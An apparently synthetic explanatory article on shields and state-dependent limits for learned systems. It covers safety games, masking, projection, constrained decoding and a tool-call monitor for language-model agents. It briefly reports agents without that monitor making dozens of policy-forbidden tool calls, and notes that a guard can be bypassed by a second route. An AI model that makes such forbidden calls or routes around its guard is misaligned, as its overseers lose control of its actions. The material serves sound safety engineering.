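# Limiting what a learning system may do according to the state it is in, and proving that the limit holds

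## What does it mean to limit a system's outputs by the state it is in?

A learning system is a program that learns its behaviour from examples or by trial and error instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such systems steer vehicles, advise pilots and handle customers' orders, but even their designers often cannot predict how they will act in situations their training did not include. One remedy is to restrict the system from outside, so that only certain outputs can take effect in each kind of situation. For example, an aircraft adviser may not report "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is dead ahead, and a sales agent may not issue a refund before the customer confirms. The idea comes from control engineering and from formal methods, the branch of computer science that states requirements mathematically and proves that a system meets them. The restriction can be far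 simpler than the learned system, so a proof about the restriction may succeed where a proof about the learned system would not.

### The cart and the basic terms

A cart runs on a straight track that ends in a drop. There are *d* free cells between the cart and the drop, and the cart's speed *v* is 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step, a controller changes the speed by at most one, and the cart then moves forward a number of cells equal to its new speed. The cart falls if the new speed is greater than *d*. With *d* = 6 and *v* = 2, the controller can pick a speed of 1, 2 or 3. If it picks 3, the cart has three free cells left and a speed of 3.

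The pair (*d*, *v*) is the cart's *state*. In general, a state consists of the facts about the environment, past or present, on which an action's safety depends. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model exchange a shop's order only if the order belongs to the customer and the customer has confirmed that specific exchange, so its state includes the shop's records and the conversation so far. An *observation* is the information about the state that the system gets from sensors or a database, and it can be wrong. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns observations into outputs. The *output space* is everything the system could emit, which is four speeds for the cart and every possible text and tool call for a language model that operates software.

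To avoid writing a separate rule for every state, designers group states into *state classes* and give each class a *permitted set*, the outputs allowed there. The limit is then a map from classes to permitted sets. If *c*(*s*) is the class of state *s*, and *P*(*k*) is the permitted set of class *k*, every output *a* in state *s* must satisfy *a* ∈ *P*(*c*(*s*)). The grouping can be coarse. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes the water level in a 100-litre hot-water tank with three labels: less than 1 litre, 1 to 99 litres, and more than 99 litres.

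A traffic light shows a whole map at a glance. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, take a crossing between a highway and a farm road and impose three requirements. Both roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes straight from one road to the other without a moment of red for both. This gives four classes:

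| State class | Permitted lights (highway / farm road) |
|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle approaching | red / red |
| No emergency vehicle, highway had green last | green / red, red / red |
| No emergency vehicle, farm road had green last | red / green, red / red |
| No emergency vehicle, both had red last | green / red, red / green, red / red |

The state includes the previous lights only because of the ban on a direct switch. Without that ban, the table would need only two rows. The controller may also use car sensors, pedestrians' buttons, the time of day and the weather, but the table includes none of these inputs, so it stays small even if the controller is large.

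The three requirements are the *specification*, the exact statement of what must never happen or which outputs are allowed when. A *guard* is a component outside the policy that checks or restricts its outputs before they take effect; engineers also call it a shield, monitor, gate or guardrail. The *world model* is the mathematical description of how actions change the state. In the cart's world model, the new speed *v*′ differs from *v* by at most one, and the new distance is *d* − *v*′. The traffic light hardly needs a world model, because its requirements are about the lights themselves. The cart needs one because no speed is bad in itself, and we can work out where a speed leads only from the world model.

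A guard may also refuse too much. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) distinguish the actions that are safe in a state from the smaller set that a verification method can confirm as safe. Such a method is *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a dangerous action, but it may reject a harmless one. A guard is *permissive* if it forbids no more than the specification requires. A guard can easily be sound without being permissive, for example by holding the cart at speed 0 forever.

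### Penalties and limits

The common way to discourage bad outputs is to penalise them. In reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, a designer can subtract a hundred points whenever the cart falls, and the cart will then fall less and less often. Krasowski and colleagues class this as a soft constraint: the system can still try every action in every state, is often unsafe early in training, and usually settles on safer behaviour, but with no formal guarantee. The penalty may omit something that matters, and even with a well-chosen penalty, the policy can go wrong in states unlike those it trained on. Even if the cart falls in only one run out of 10,000 on average, the probability that it falls at least once in 10,000 independent runs is about 63 percent.

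A limit, by contrast, removes the fatal speed from the system's options, whatever reward it would bring. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) compares a drone that only loses reward for collisions with one that also has a guard to enforce a limit. Each learns to deliver packages in a grid world where a second drone shares the airspace, and the guard's world model assumes that this second drone actively tries to collide. The unguarded drone collided many times before it learned to keep clear, and it ended with about the same reward as the guarded one. The guarded drone never collided, during or after training, and learned the task in a fraction of the time. It learned faster partly because avoiding the other drone was the hard part of the task and the guard handled that. Könighofer and colleagues also warn that a guard can slow learning, because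 a system may learn something general from visiting unsafe states.

Designers can combine a penalty with the guard. Alshiekh and colleagues consider a system that receives a penalty each time the guard overrules it, so it learns that the action was a poor choice without ever carrying it out. This does not guarantee that the final policy will avoid such actions, so the guard has to stay on after training.

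One advantage of penalties, which Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge, is that they require no world model. A hard limit like the cart's is not available if nobody can write down how actions change the state, and it may not be worth the trouble if mistakes do little harm.

### Testing and proof

If a team has built its cart, with or without a guard, and wants to know whether the cart can fall, it can run the cart many times and watch. These runs are only a sample of the possible cases, and the rarer the failure, the more likely the sample is to miss it. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that autonomous vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries.

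The lower figure follows from a short calculation. If a vehicle causes a death with probability *p* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To exclude a rate as high as *p* with 95 percent confidence, this chance must be no more than 0.05, which takes about 3/*p* miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the RAND researchers' example, in which a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles requires 275 million miles without a death.

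If a program has finitely many inputs, someone can prove that it has no bugs by trying them all. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra knew this exception to his remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The cart is such a case. With at most ten free cells, it has 44 states and 110 combinations of a state with a speed it can reach next, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. A camera image or a customer's message has far too many possible values for this.

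A proof can cover more cases because it reasons about whole groups of them at once. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs to a proof: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property the system should have. The verifier, a program that does the check, outputs yes or no. A no typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property.

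All three inputs are hard to provide for a learned system. It may be impossible to list all the relevant variables of rush-hour traffic. Nobody has an exact definition of recognising a pedestrian. A neural network is hard to model, especially if it keeps learning. A guard removes much of the difficulty with the network, because the proof can cover any output from the policy, provided the guard blocks the unsafe ones. For the specification, Seshia and colleagues advise describing the behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as a minimum distance from every object, rather than that of its image recogniser. A guard does not make the environment any easier to model.

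A proof therefore covers all cases under stated assumptions, and the assumptions deserve as much attention as the proof. For example, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on a version of the compression library zlib that its developers had verified in Lean, a language for writing programs together with machine-checked proofs. The attack fed the program huge numbers of odd inputs. The verified code produced no memory errors over 105 million runs, according to a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026) under the same title. The attack found two bugs, both outside the boundary of the proofs. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's own runtime, the supporting software on which the verified program runs, which the proofs had assumed was correct.

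### Three conditions for a guarantee

For a state-dependent limit, what the proof takes for granted comes down to three conditions:

1. The guard assigns the current state to the right class.
2. The permitted set for that class is enough to stay safe: every output in it leads to a state from which the system can go on avoiding harm.
3. The output that takes effect lies inside the permitted set.

Suppose the cart starts in a state from which it can stay on the track. It never falls if, at every step, the guard identifies the state, each permitted speed leads to another state from which the cart can stay on the track, and the cart moves at one of those speeds. The proof is by induction, since each step ends in a state where the same reasoning applies to the next. Krasowski and colleagues base their account of provably safe learning on the same induction.

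Suppose the cart is three cells from the drop and moving at speed 2. Its controller can choose 1, 2 or 3 as the next speed. Speeds 1 and 2 leave room to stop, as a calculation in a later section confirms. Speed 3 takes the cart to the last free cell, where it can slow only to 2, so it goes over the drop. The permitted set is therefore {1, 2}, but the cart can end up at speed 3 in three unrelated ways.

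The distance sensor may report six cells when there are three. The guard then allows speed 3, which is fine at six cells. Its table is correct and it enforces the table correctly, but it has looked up the wrong row. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, a shield, keeps a system out of states marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Rules about text have the same problem. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of guards for language-model agents, gives the example of a rule about messages that contain personal information. Only a fallible judge can decide whether a message contains any, so a guarantee for that rule holds relative to the judge's verdicts.

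The permitted set can also be wrong even when the sensor is right. A designer might forbid only speeds that would carry the cart over the edge in the current step. With three free cells, speed 3 passes that check, and the cart goes over the edge one step later. A verifier with a correct world model would return this run as a counterexample, but it could not help if the world model were wrong. On a wet track, the cart might pick the permitted speed of 2, arrive one cell from the drop, brake, and keep sliding at speed 2, over the edge. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments on this kind of error, in which guards that rely on single best estimates of learned probabilities can violate the safety requirement they are meant to enforce.

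Finally, the sensor and the table may both be right, but the policy picks 3 and nothing stops it. The cart may have no guard because its designer trusted the training, or it may have a guard that a second route to the motor bypasses.

Sankar and colleagues prove a guarantee with the same structure for tool calls. If the observations faithfully reflect the shop's database, and every call with consequences passes through the monitor, the agent cannot cause a change that the written policy denies. The people who review the policy must judge whether it is good enough. When Sankar and colleagues tested agents on simulated customer service, those without the monitor carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and those with it carried out none, as the theorem predicts. That zero covers only violations of the written policy.

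### From supervisory control to shields

The idea is older than modern machine learning. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied systems that change state through separate events, such as a machine breaking down or a part arriving at a workstation. Their later survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, defines a supervisor as a map from the events so far to the set of events that may come next, which is the same as the permitted set. The supervisor cannot prevent some events, such as breakdowns, so it must always permit them.

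In one example, a cat and a mouse move through a maze of one-way doors. A supervisor can shut every door but one. It must never let the animals be in the same room, while leaving them as much freedom as possible and a way back to where they started. The supervisor needs only two internal states to do this. Once either animal leaves its starting room, the supervisor closes doors to isolate the other.

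Engineers' reactions to the theory ranged from indifference to hostility, as Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) recall in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*. One anonymous reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering". The third journal to consider the paper on the theory accepted it. Size was a more lasting obstacle. Ten machines with five states each have about ten million joint states.

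Bloem and colleagues introduced the name "shield" in 2015, in work on hardware too complex to verify in full. Earlier enforcement methods halted a program when it violated a rule, or delayed its actions until they had been shown to be harmless. A circuit that must produce an output at every clock tick can do neither. Their shield corrects a wrong output in the same tick, only when necessary and as little as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues extended the construction to reinforcement learning in a 2018 conference paper. Their motivating example is similar to the cart. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before there is anything abnormal to detect, so the shield has to plan ahead.

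By 2026 much of this had become routine for small simulated worlds. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that automatically derives the world model from the simulation, computes the risk of every action in every state, and tells the learning system at each step which actions are allowed. One demonstration uses a slippery cliff above lava. The same terms are now applied to language models that operate software. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the safety of such models, lists shields and supervisory controllers among the safeguards for tool use, along with spending caps and human approval for irreversible actions.

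## How can a learned system be kept inside the permitted set?

The cart in the earlier example is three cells from the drop and moving at speed 2. It may slow down or hold its speed, but it may not speed up. The next section explains how to work out such permitted sets. This section assumes that a table already lists them and that the only uncertainty is whether the policy will stay within them. Many learned policies choose actions at random, using learned probabilities. In this example, the cart's policy gives a probability of 0.1 to slowing down, 0.2 to holding its speed and 0.7 to speeding up. An engineer can remove the forbidden option before the policy chooses, or correct a forbidden choice afterwards.

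### Masking, replacement and projection

*Masking* takes the option away beforehand. It sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and rescales the others so that they again add up to one. With *P*(*s*) as the permitted set in state *s*, Krasowski and colleagues define the masked policy as

π_m(*a* | *s*) = φ(*s*, *a*) · π(*a* | *s*) / Σ π(*b* | *s*), summed over all *b* in *P*(*s*),

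where φ(*s*, *a*) is 1 if *a* is permitted and 0 if it is not. For the cart, the sum is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The masked probabilities are therefore 0.1/0.3 = 1/3 for slowing down, 0.2/0.3 = 2/3 for holding and 0 for speeding up. Holding is still twice as likely as slowing down, as it was before.

If no action is permitted, the sum is zero and the formula is undefined. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, switch to a default policy in that case. Some learning methods don't use probabilities. They estimate the long-term reward of each action and choose the action with the highest estimate, so the mask restricts the comparison to permitted actions. The mask must also apply when the method estimates the value of the next state. Otherwise the estimate includes rewards from actions the system can never take.

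Masking requires knowing the whole permitted set before the system chooses an action. This is easy with three speeds, but a vehicle with continuous steering and throttle has infinitely many actions, and the permitted ones can form an irregular shape that is hard to compute.

*Replacement* checks only the action the policy has chosen. If that action is forbidden, the guard executes another, either a random member of the permitted set or a fixed fallback such as braking. A guard with a fixed fallback can work without the rest of the permitted set, which helps when time is short. However, the substitute may have little relation to the policy's choice. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, warn that this can prevent the system from finishing its task.

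*Projection* executes the permitted action closest to the chosen one:

*ã* = the *b* in *P*(*s*) that minimises ‖*b* − *a*‖.

Suppose two motors share a battery. Each can draw between 0 and 1 unit of power, but together they may draw no more than 1. The policy outputs (1, 0.8), which exceeds the shared limit by 0.8. The closest permitted point is (0.6, 0.4), which reduces each motor's power by half of the excess and is about 0.57 away from the original output. Cutting only the first motor's power, to give (0.2, 0.8), would also meet the limit, but that point is 0.8 away.

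All these methods keep the cart on the track, yet they make it behave quite differently:

| Method | Slow down | Hold | Speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Masking | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Replacement by a random permitted action | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Replacement by slowing down | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Projection | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |

Projection makes the smallest correction, which may not be the best one, as *FAITH* (2026) points out. If a car is heading slightly to the right of an obstacle's centre, projection will steer it past on the right, even if its exit is on the left. When no action is permitted, projection also can't identify the least harmful one. Krasowski and colleagues found that small rounding errors sometimes left the minimisation without a solution, so they still needed a fallback. Projection also puts the system on the edge of the permitted set, where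 it often has little room for its next step, and a few bad choices in a row can leave it almost none.

### The limit as a layer of the network

The guard can be a separate step after the network or the network's last layer. In the second design, the earlier layers compute a raw action, and the last layer solves the projection problem and outputs the solution. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares the two designs, which execute the same actions and differ only in training. Training changes the network's weights along a *gradient*, the direction in which small changes most increase the expected reward. If the projection is a layer, the gradient passes through it and reflects how the executed action changes with the raw one. If the projection is outside the network, the learner has to infer its effect from experience.

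Both designs suffer from what Markgraf and colleagues call *action aliasing*. In the battery example, the raw actions (1, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.5) all project to (0.6, 0.4), so they earn the same reward. A policy that moves from the first to the third gets closer to the permitted set, but its reward does not improve. When the guard is a layer, the gradient in that direction is exactly zero. The same would be true with the guard outside if the reward estimate were perfect, but errors in a real estimate can leave a slight slope for the policy to follow. This helps explain why aliasing did more damage to the layer than to the outside guard in the experiments.

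The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction. With a factor of 1, the three raw actions receive penalties of 0.32, 0.08 and 0.02, which restores a slope towards the permitted set. Applying the penalty to the reward is enough for an outside guard. It does not help the layer, because the gradient still vanishes as it passes through the projection, so the layer's penalty has to be added to the training objective separately. With suitable remedies, the layer matched or beat the improved outside guard in a range of environments. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs produce identical updates for one common family of algorithms, in which the policy chooses at random and the learner estimates only the value of states.

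*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses a similar penalty, called an anticipation loss, also to make its guard more reliable by keeping the policy close to the permitted set. The guard relies on a linear approximation that becomes less accurate the further the raw action is from a safe one, so large corrections may be wrong.

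Another kind of layer avoids aliasing by squeezing the entire range of actions into the permitted set. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, describe a *ray mask*, which scales each action along a straight line from the centre of the permitted set. Suppose the cart can choose any speed from 0 to 3, but only speeds up to 2 are permitted. The centre of the permitted range is 1. The full range extends 2 units above that centre and the permitted range extends only 1, so the mask halves the distance from the centre for every speed above it. A speed of 3 becomes 2, and 2 becomes 1.5. Different raw speeds still lead to different executed speeds, so the learner loses no information. However, the mask also changes actions that were already permitted, and the network has to learn to output 3 when it needs 2.

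Stolz and colleagues also tried the direct counterpart of the masking formula, which cuts the forbidden part out of a continuous probability distribution. For a simulated walking robot with six controls, training this way took about 170 times as long as training without a mask, while training with the ray mask took 2.7 times as long.

### Which method works best?

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and keeping a small drone hovering while random disturbances push it. All three methods used the same set of safe states. They trained each combination of method and task with five learning algorithms and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

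No guarded system left the safe states, as the theory predicts. In tests of the trained drone controllers, three of the unguarded algorithms had violation rates between 0.94 and 0.96. A fourth, which chose from a short list of actions, broke the limit during training but not in the tests, where it received as much reward as the best guarded version of the same algorithm.

Averaged over the five algorithms, replacement by a random permitted action earned the most reward. The average hides a lot of variation, as the drone results for two widely used algorithms, PPO and TD3, show. Rewards closer to zero are better:

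| Algorithm | No guard | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Masking was the worst of the three guards with PPO and the best with TD3. The standard deviations of the guarded results lie between 0.03 and 0.10, so some of the gaps may be noise. Masking was also at a disadvantage because the version tested could only handle permitted sets shaped like a box around the centre of the action space, so it had to leave out permitted actions outside the box.

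Stolz and colleagues removed this handicap in the later study that introduced the ray mask, and masking did better. In a task where a point has to get around an obstacle to a goal, the average score was 19 with their best mask, −60 with random replacement and −71 with no guard. Masking and replacement were about equal on two drone tasks. For a walking robot that had to respect a power limit, the score was about 1,940 with the ray mask and 235 with replacement. Based on the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking has the advantage when the permitted set is not too small a part of the action space. The walking robot is an exception, since masking had its largest advantage there even though less than a tenth of the robot's actions were permitted.

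No method is best in every case, so the choice depends mostly on what the engineer can compute. Krasowski and colleagues find masking easy and effective for a short list of actions. For continuous actions, they favour replacing a forbidden action with a fallback and adding a small penalty. They do not recommend projection unless the limit is already available as constraints that an optimiser can handle.

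### What a guard does to learning

When the cart's policy chooses speed 3 and the guard executes speed 2, the cart earns some reward, and the learner has to record which action earned it. Recording the executed speed seems more truthful. But PPO assumes that its data come from its own current policy, and speed 2 came from the guard. In the drone experiments with PPO and random replacement, Krasowski and colleagues obtained these results:

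| What the learner records | Reward | Share of steps in which the guard intervened |
|---|---|---|
| The executed action | −0.43 | 86% |
| The chosen action | −0.39 | 23% |
| The chosen action, with a penalty for each intervention | −0.28 | 10% |

Recording the executed action produced a policy that the guard had to overrule almost all the time. This is a problem for PPO in particular; algorithms that can learn from other policies' data are less affected. The penalty gave the best average results across the algorithms, though it brings back some of the difficulty of designing a reward. If the penalty is badly chosen, the system may learn to avoid it and neglect the task.

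A guard also changes which actions the system tries. Masking preserves the relative frequency of the permitted actions, whereas projection concentrates attempts at the edge of the permitted set and a fixed fallback repeats a single action. Krasowski and colleagues found that guarded systems earned more reward at the start of training and then converged about as fast as unguarded ones, or faster. On the harder of Stolz and colleagues' two drone tasks, the unguarded system never learned anything useful. In the demonstrations in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the masked system soon reached a high reward with few violations. The unguarded system also reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

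A guard may also hinder learning. The guarded system misses what it could learn from unsafe states, and it can stall because of aliasing. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a guard that steps in only at the last moment may force the system into safe but poor behaviour. The conflict between safety and learning is sharpest when the guard is still learning which actions are safe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a guard that updates itself from new data, some of which has to come from actions it currently forbids.

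A guard need not lower a system's final performance, even if it affects how fast the system learns. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a perfectly permissive guard, which intervenes only when an action would leave the largest possible safe set. The best safe policy uses only permitted actions, so the guard never intervenes and the policy earns the same reward as it would without the guard. The best guarded policy therefore earns at least as much as the best safe policy. It cannot earn more, because it executes only permitted actions and is therefore a safe policy itself.

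The first half of this argument fails if the guard blocks an action that the best safe policy needs. The theorem also assumes that the world's rules stay fixed and that training starts in a safe state. It covers the end result of learning, but not how long learning takes. In simulated tests by Oh and colleagues, guarded systems committed no violations during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of unguarded systems.

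The theorem applies only if the same guard stays on after training, because training does not penalize a policy for choosing forbidden actions that the guard corrects. For example, the masked cart never executes "speed up" in the state near the drop, so no experience there directly lowers the original 0.7 probability of choosing it. If someone removes the mask, the cart speeds up there in seven cases out of ten.

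*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) suggests that engineers may discard the shield once the system has learned an optimal policy, but keep it if that policy has no safety guarantee of its own. Most neural networks have no such guarantee, so the shield stays unless someone can prove that the network stays within the limit without it, which a later section covers.

Swapping the guard for a different one is also risky. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats using the same guard in training and deployment as critical, because the policy learns to avoid needless interventions by that particular guard. A policy trained without any guard may repeatedly attempt actions that a guard added later blocks. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such a system alternated between attempting a forbidden action and being corrected.

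### Constrained decoding: masking for text

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At every step, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. *Constrained decoding* applies the masking formula to these probabilities. The engineer supplies a grammar, an exact description of the valid texts, for instance the format of a tool call. The state is the text so far, and the permitted set contains every token after which the text can still become valid. If a field must hold a whole number, the mask removes all letters and leaves the digits.

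The guarantee follows from the same induction as the cart's. Each permitted token leaves at least one valid way to finish the text, so the finished text is valid. If a length limit cuts the text off early, it may be only the beginning of a valid text.

Text can fit the grammar and still be wrong, because a grammar for refunds accepts any order number with the right number of digits, including another customer's. The engineer can rebuild the grammar before each call to accept only the orders listed under the current customer. If the shop's records are right, the mask then blocks other customers' orders, but the model can still choose one of the customer's own orders that the complaint wasn't about.

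The mask can also push the model towards answers it would rarely have given. Suppose a shop's system accepts only "cancel order" and "keep order". A customer writes about a subscription, and the model starts its answer with "cancel" with probability 0.6 and "keep" with probability 0.4. After "cancel", it continues with "subscription" 90 percent of the time and "order" 10 percent of the time. After "keep", it continues with "order" 90 percent of the time. Without a mask, the probability of "cancel order" is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and that of "keep order" is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. "Cancel order" therefore makes up only about 14 percent of the valid answers (0.06/0.42).

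With the mask, both first words remain possible because each has a valid ending, so the model still starts with "cancel" 60 percent of the time. At the next step "subscription" is forbidden, which leaves only "order". The system therefore cancels the order in 60 percent of cases instead of 14 percent. The masking formula preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted tokens within each step, but it doesn't adjust them for how unlikely the valid endings that follow are under the model.

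One way to avoid this distortion is to let the model write freely and discard its answers until one is valid. The valid answers then keep their original proportions. This takes 1/0.42, or about 2.4, attempts on average in this example, but a thousand if only one answer in a thousand is valid.

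## Which actions have to be forbidden in which states?

Besides the actions that do harm at once, we have to forbid those that make later harm unavoidable. The cart's choice of speed 3 with three free cells was one of these. Speed 2 with two free cells is another, because the cart reaches the edge without falling but can then slow down only to 1, so it falls on its next move.

With at most ten free cells, the cart falls immediately in 15 of the 110 combinations of state and next speed. In another nine, it stays on the track at first but will fall later whatever it does. A guard has to forbid all 24, so it must look ahead. No fixed number of steps is enough in general, because the guard would have to look further ahead for a faster cart.

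### A game against the environment

The cart moves exactly as its controller chooses, but in most systems the result also depends on things the controller doesn't control, such as the wind or other vehicles. Formal methods treat this as a *safety game* between two players. In each state, the system picks an action, and the environment then picks one of the outcomes that the world model allows for that action. The system wins if it never reaches an unsafe state, such as a crash. The environment is treated as an opponent, even though it isn't trying to cause a crash, so that the result covers everything it might do.

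Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone flying among buildings, with a wind from the southwest. One building occupies cells 5A and 5B of a grid, and the drone is next to it in 4A. In the part of the grid they analyse, the drone can fly north or east. If it flies east, it hits the building. If it flies north, the wind can push it northeast into 5B. The drone has not crashed in 4A, but neither move is guaranteed to avoid a crash.

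A state like 4A is *dangerous*. A state is *safe* if the system can avoid unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does. The safe states form the *safe set*, which game theorists call the winning region.

### Working backwards from the fall

To find the dangerous states, a program starts with the unsafe ones and works backwards. In each round, it adds every state in which the environment has a harmful reply to every available action, meaning an outcome that is already on the list. It stops when a round adds nothing. If *D*₀ is the set of unsafe states, the rule is

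*D*ᵢ₊₁ = *D*ᵢ ∪ {*s* : every action in *s* has a possible outcome in *D*ᵢ}.

As *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) explains, *D*ᵢ contains the states from which the environment can force an unsafe state in at most *i* steps. For the cart, whose actions have only one outcome each, the program needs three rounds. The pairs in the table give the number of free cells and the current speed:

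| Round | States added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The cart has fallen | The specification forbids it |
| 1 | (0, 2), (0, 3), (1, 3) | Even braking takes the cart over the edge |
| 2 | (2, 3) | Braking leads to (0, 2), and holding the speed takes the cart over the edge |
| 3 | None | The program stops |

Only four of the cart's 44 states are dangerous. The guard permits an action if all its possible outcomes are safe states, which gives the following table:

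| Free cells | Highest permitted speed | Permitted from speed 0 | From speed 1 | From speed 2 | From speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | none |
| 1 or 2 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | none |
| 3 to 5 | 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 6 or more | 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 |

The limits agree with a direct calculation. If the cart picks speed *v*′ and then brakes as hard as it can, it covers *v*′ + (*v*′ − 1) + … + 1 = *v*′(*v*′ + 1)/2 cells before it stops, which is one cell for speed 1, three for speed 2 and six for speed 3. The backward computation finds these numbers without a formula for the braking distance, so it also works when no such formula is known.

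*Sparse Positional Strategies for Safety Games* (Ehlers and Moldovan, 2012) describes a version of the same computation that starts with all states and repeatedly removes any from which the system cannot be sure of staying among the rest. The states left at the end form the safe set.

Suppose a tailwind can push the cart one extra cell in each step that the cart moves, but the brakes hold the cart when it stands still. The cart then needs two free cells for speed 1, five for speed 2 and nine for speed 3. The guard must apply these stricter limits even if the wind rarely blows. If the wind could also push a standing cart, every state would be dangerous, because the wind could move the cart to the edge one cell at a time.

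The hot-water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues has an environment of this kind. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and the household draws between 0 and 1 litre per second. The level must stay below 100 litres, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The computed guard refuses to open the valve when the level, rounded down to a whole litre, is above 93, which means at 94 litres or more. Three seconds of inflow can add up to 6 litres, so if the valve opens below 94 litres, the level is still below 100 when the valve may close. If it opened at 94 litres, the level could reach 100 by then.

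The guard's decision depends on how long ago the valve last moved, so the state includes this as well as the water level. The exact flow in or out doesn't have to be known in advance, as long as it stays within the stated ranges. If it leaves them, for instance because 3 litres flow in during one second, Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won by the system. The tank may still be unsafe in that case, because the guarantee covers only environments that behave as the model describes.

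### Why this guard is safe and no stricter than necessary

Let *D* be the final list of dangerous states and *W* the safe set, which contains all the others. Every state *s* in *W* has at least one permitted action, because otherwise every action in *s* would have a possible outcome in *D*, and the program would have added *s* to the list before stopping. Every outcome of a permitted action is in *W* by definition. By the same induction as for the cart's guarantee, a system that starts in *W* stays in *W*, which contains no unsafe state.

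The guard is also permissive, because in a safe state no sound guard can allow an action that this one forbids. Suppose another guard allows such an action. The environment can respond with an outcome in *D*. If this outcome joined the list in round *i*, the environment can force the system into *D*ᵢ₋₁ at the next step, then into *D*ᵢ₋₂, and so on until it reaches an unsafe state, so the other guard is not sound.

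The most permissive guard for a safety game is unique and depends only on the current state, a classical result according to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025). If two teams start from the same world model and specification and both want to forbid as little as possible, they must therefore arrive at the same table of forbidden actions.

But "as little as possible" depends on the model. When the tank holds between 3 and 4 litres, the guard stops the valve from closing, because the household might draw 3 litres before the valve can open again. Closing it would do no harm if nobody were using hot water, but the model does not rule out a 3-litre draw. Alshiekh and colleagues prove permissiveness in this sense. For every action the guard blocks, they construct an environment, consistent with the model and everything observed so far, in which the action could lead to a violation that no later choice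 can rule out. A more precise model could let the guard allow some of these actions.

Permissiveness has practical uses beyond giving a learner more freedom. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz point out in *Permissive strategies* that a controller that permits several actions can switch to another if a temporary fault makes one unavailable. A controller that permits only one would have to wait until the fault clears. Engineers can also refine a permissive controller later, while a narrow one may already exclude the behaviour they want to add.

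Bernet and colleagues also prove that a most permissive guard exists only if the requirement is essentially a *safety property*, meaning that every violation shows up in some finite stretch of behaviour. "The cart never falls" is a safety property because a fall happens at a definite step. "The cart eventually reaches the depot" is not a safety property, because no finite delay violates it. Different guards could let the cart wait for different numbers of steps, with no upper limit, before making it go to the depot. A guard that allowed everything these guards allow could never end the wait, so the cart might never leave. Adding a deadline solves this, since "the cart reaches the depot within 30 steps" is a safety property, but the state must then include a clock.

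Guards computed separately for each rule can jointly forbid every action, so designers have to consider the rules together. Suppose a second rule forbids the cart from ever standing still. On its own, this rule permits speeds 1, 2 and 3 everywhere. At the edge, the guard against falling permits only speed 0, so no speed satisfies both guards. If the program solves one game with both rules, it finds that every state is dangerous, because a cart that never stops must reach the end of the track.

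In *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023) try to avoid solving the whole game again for each new rule. For each rule, their tool stores a set of conditions on individual moves, and it then combines these sets. Some sets conflict when combined, which forces a new computation, but this rarely happened in their benchmarks.

### States with no permitted action

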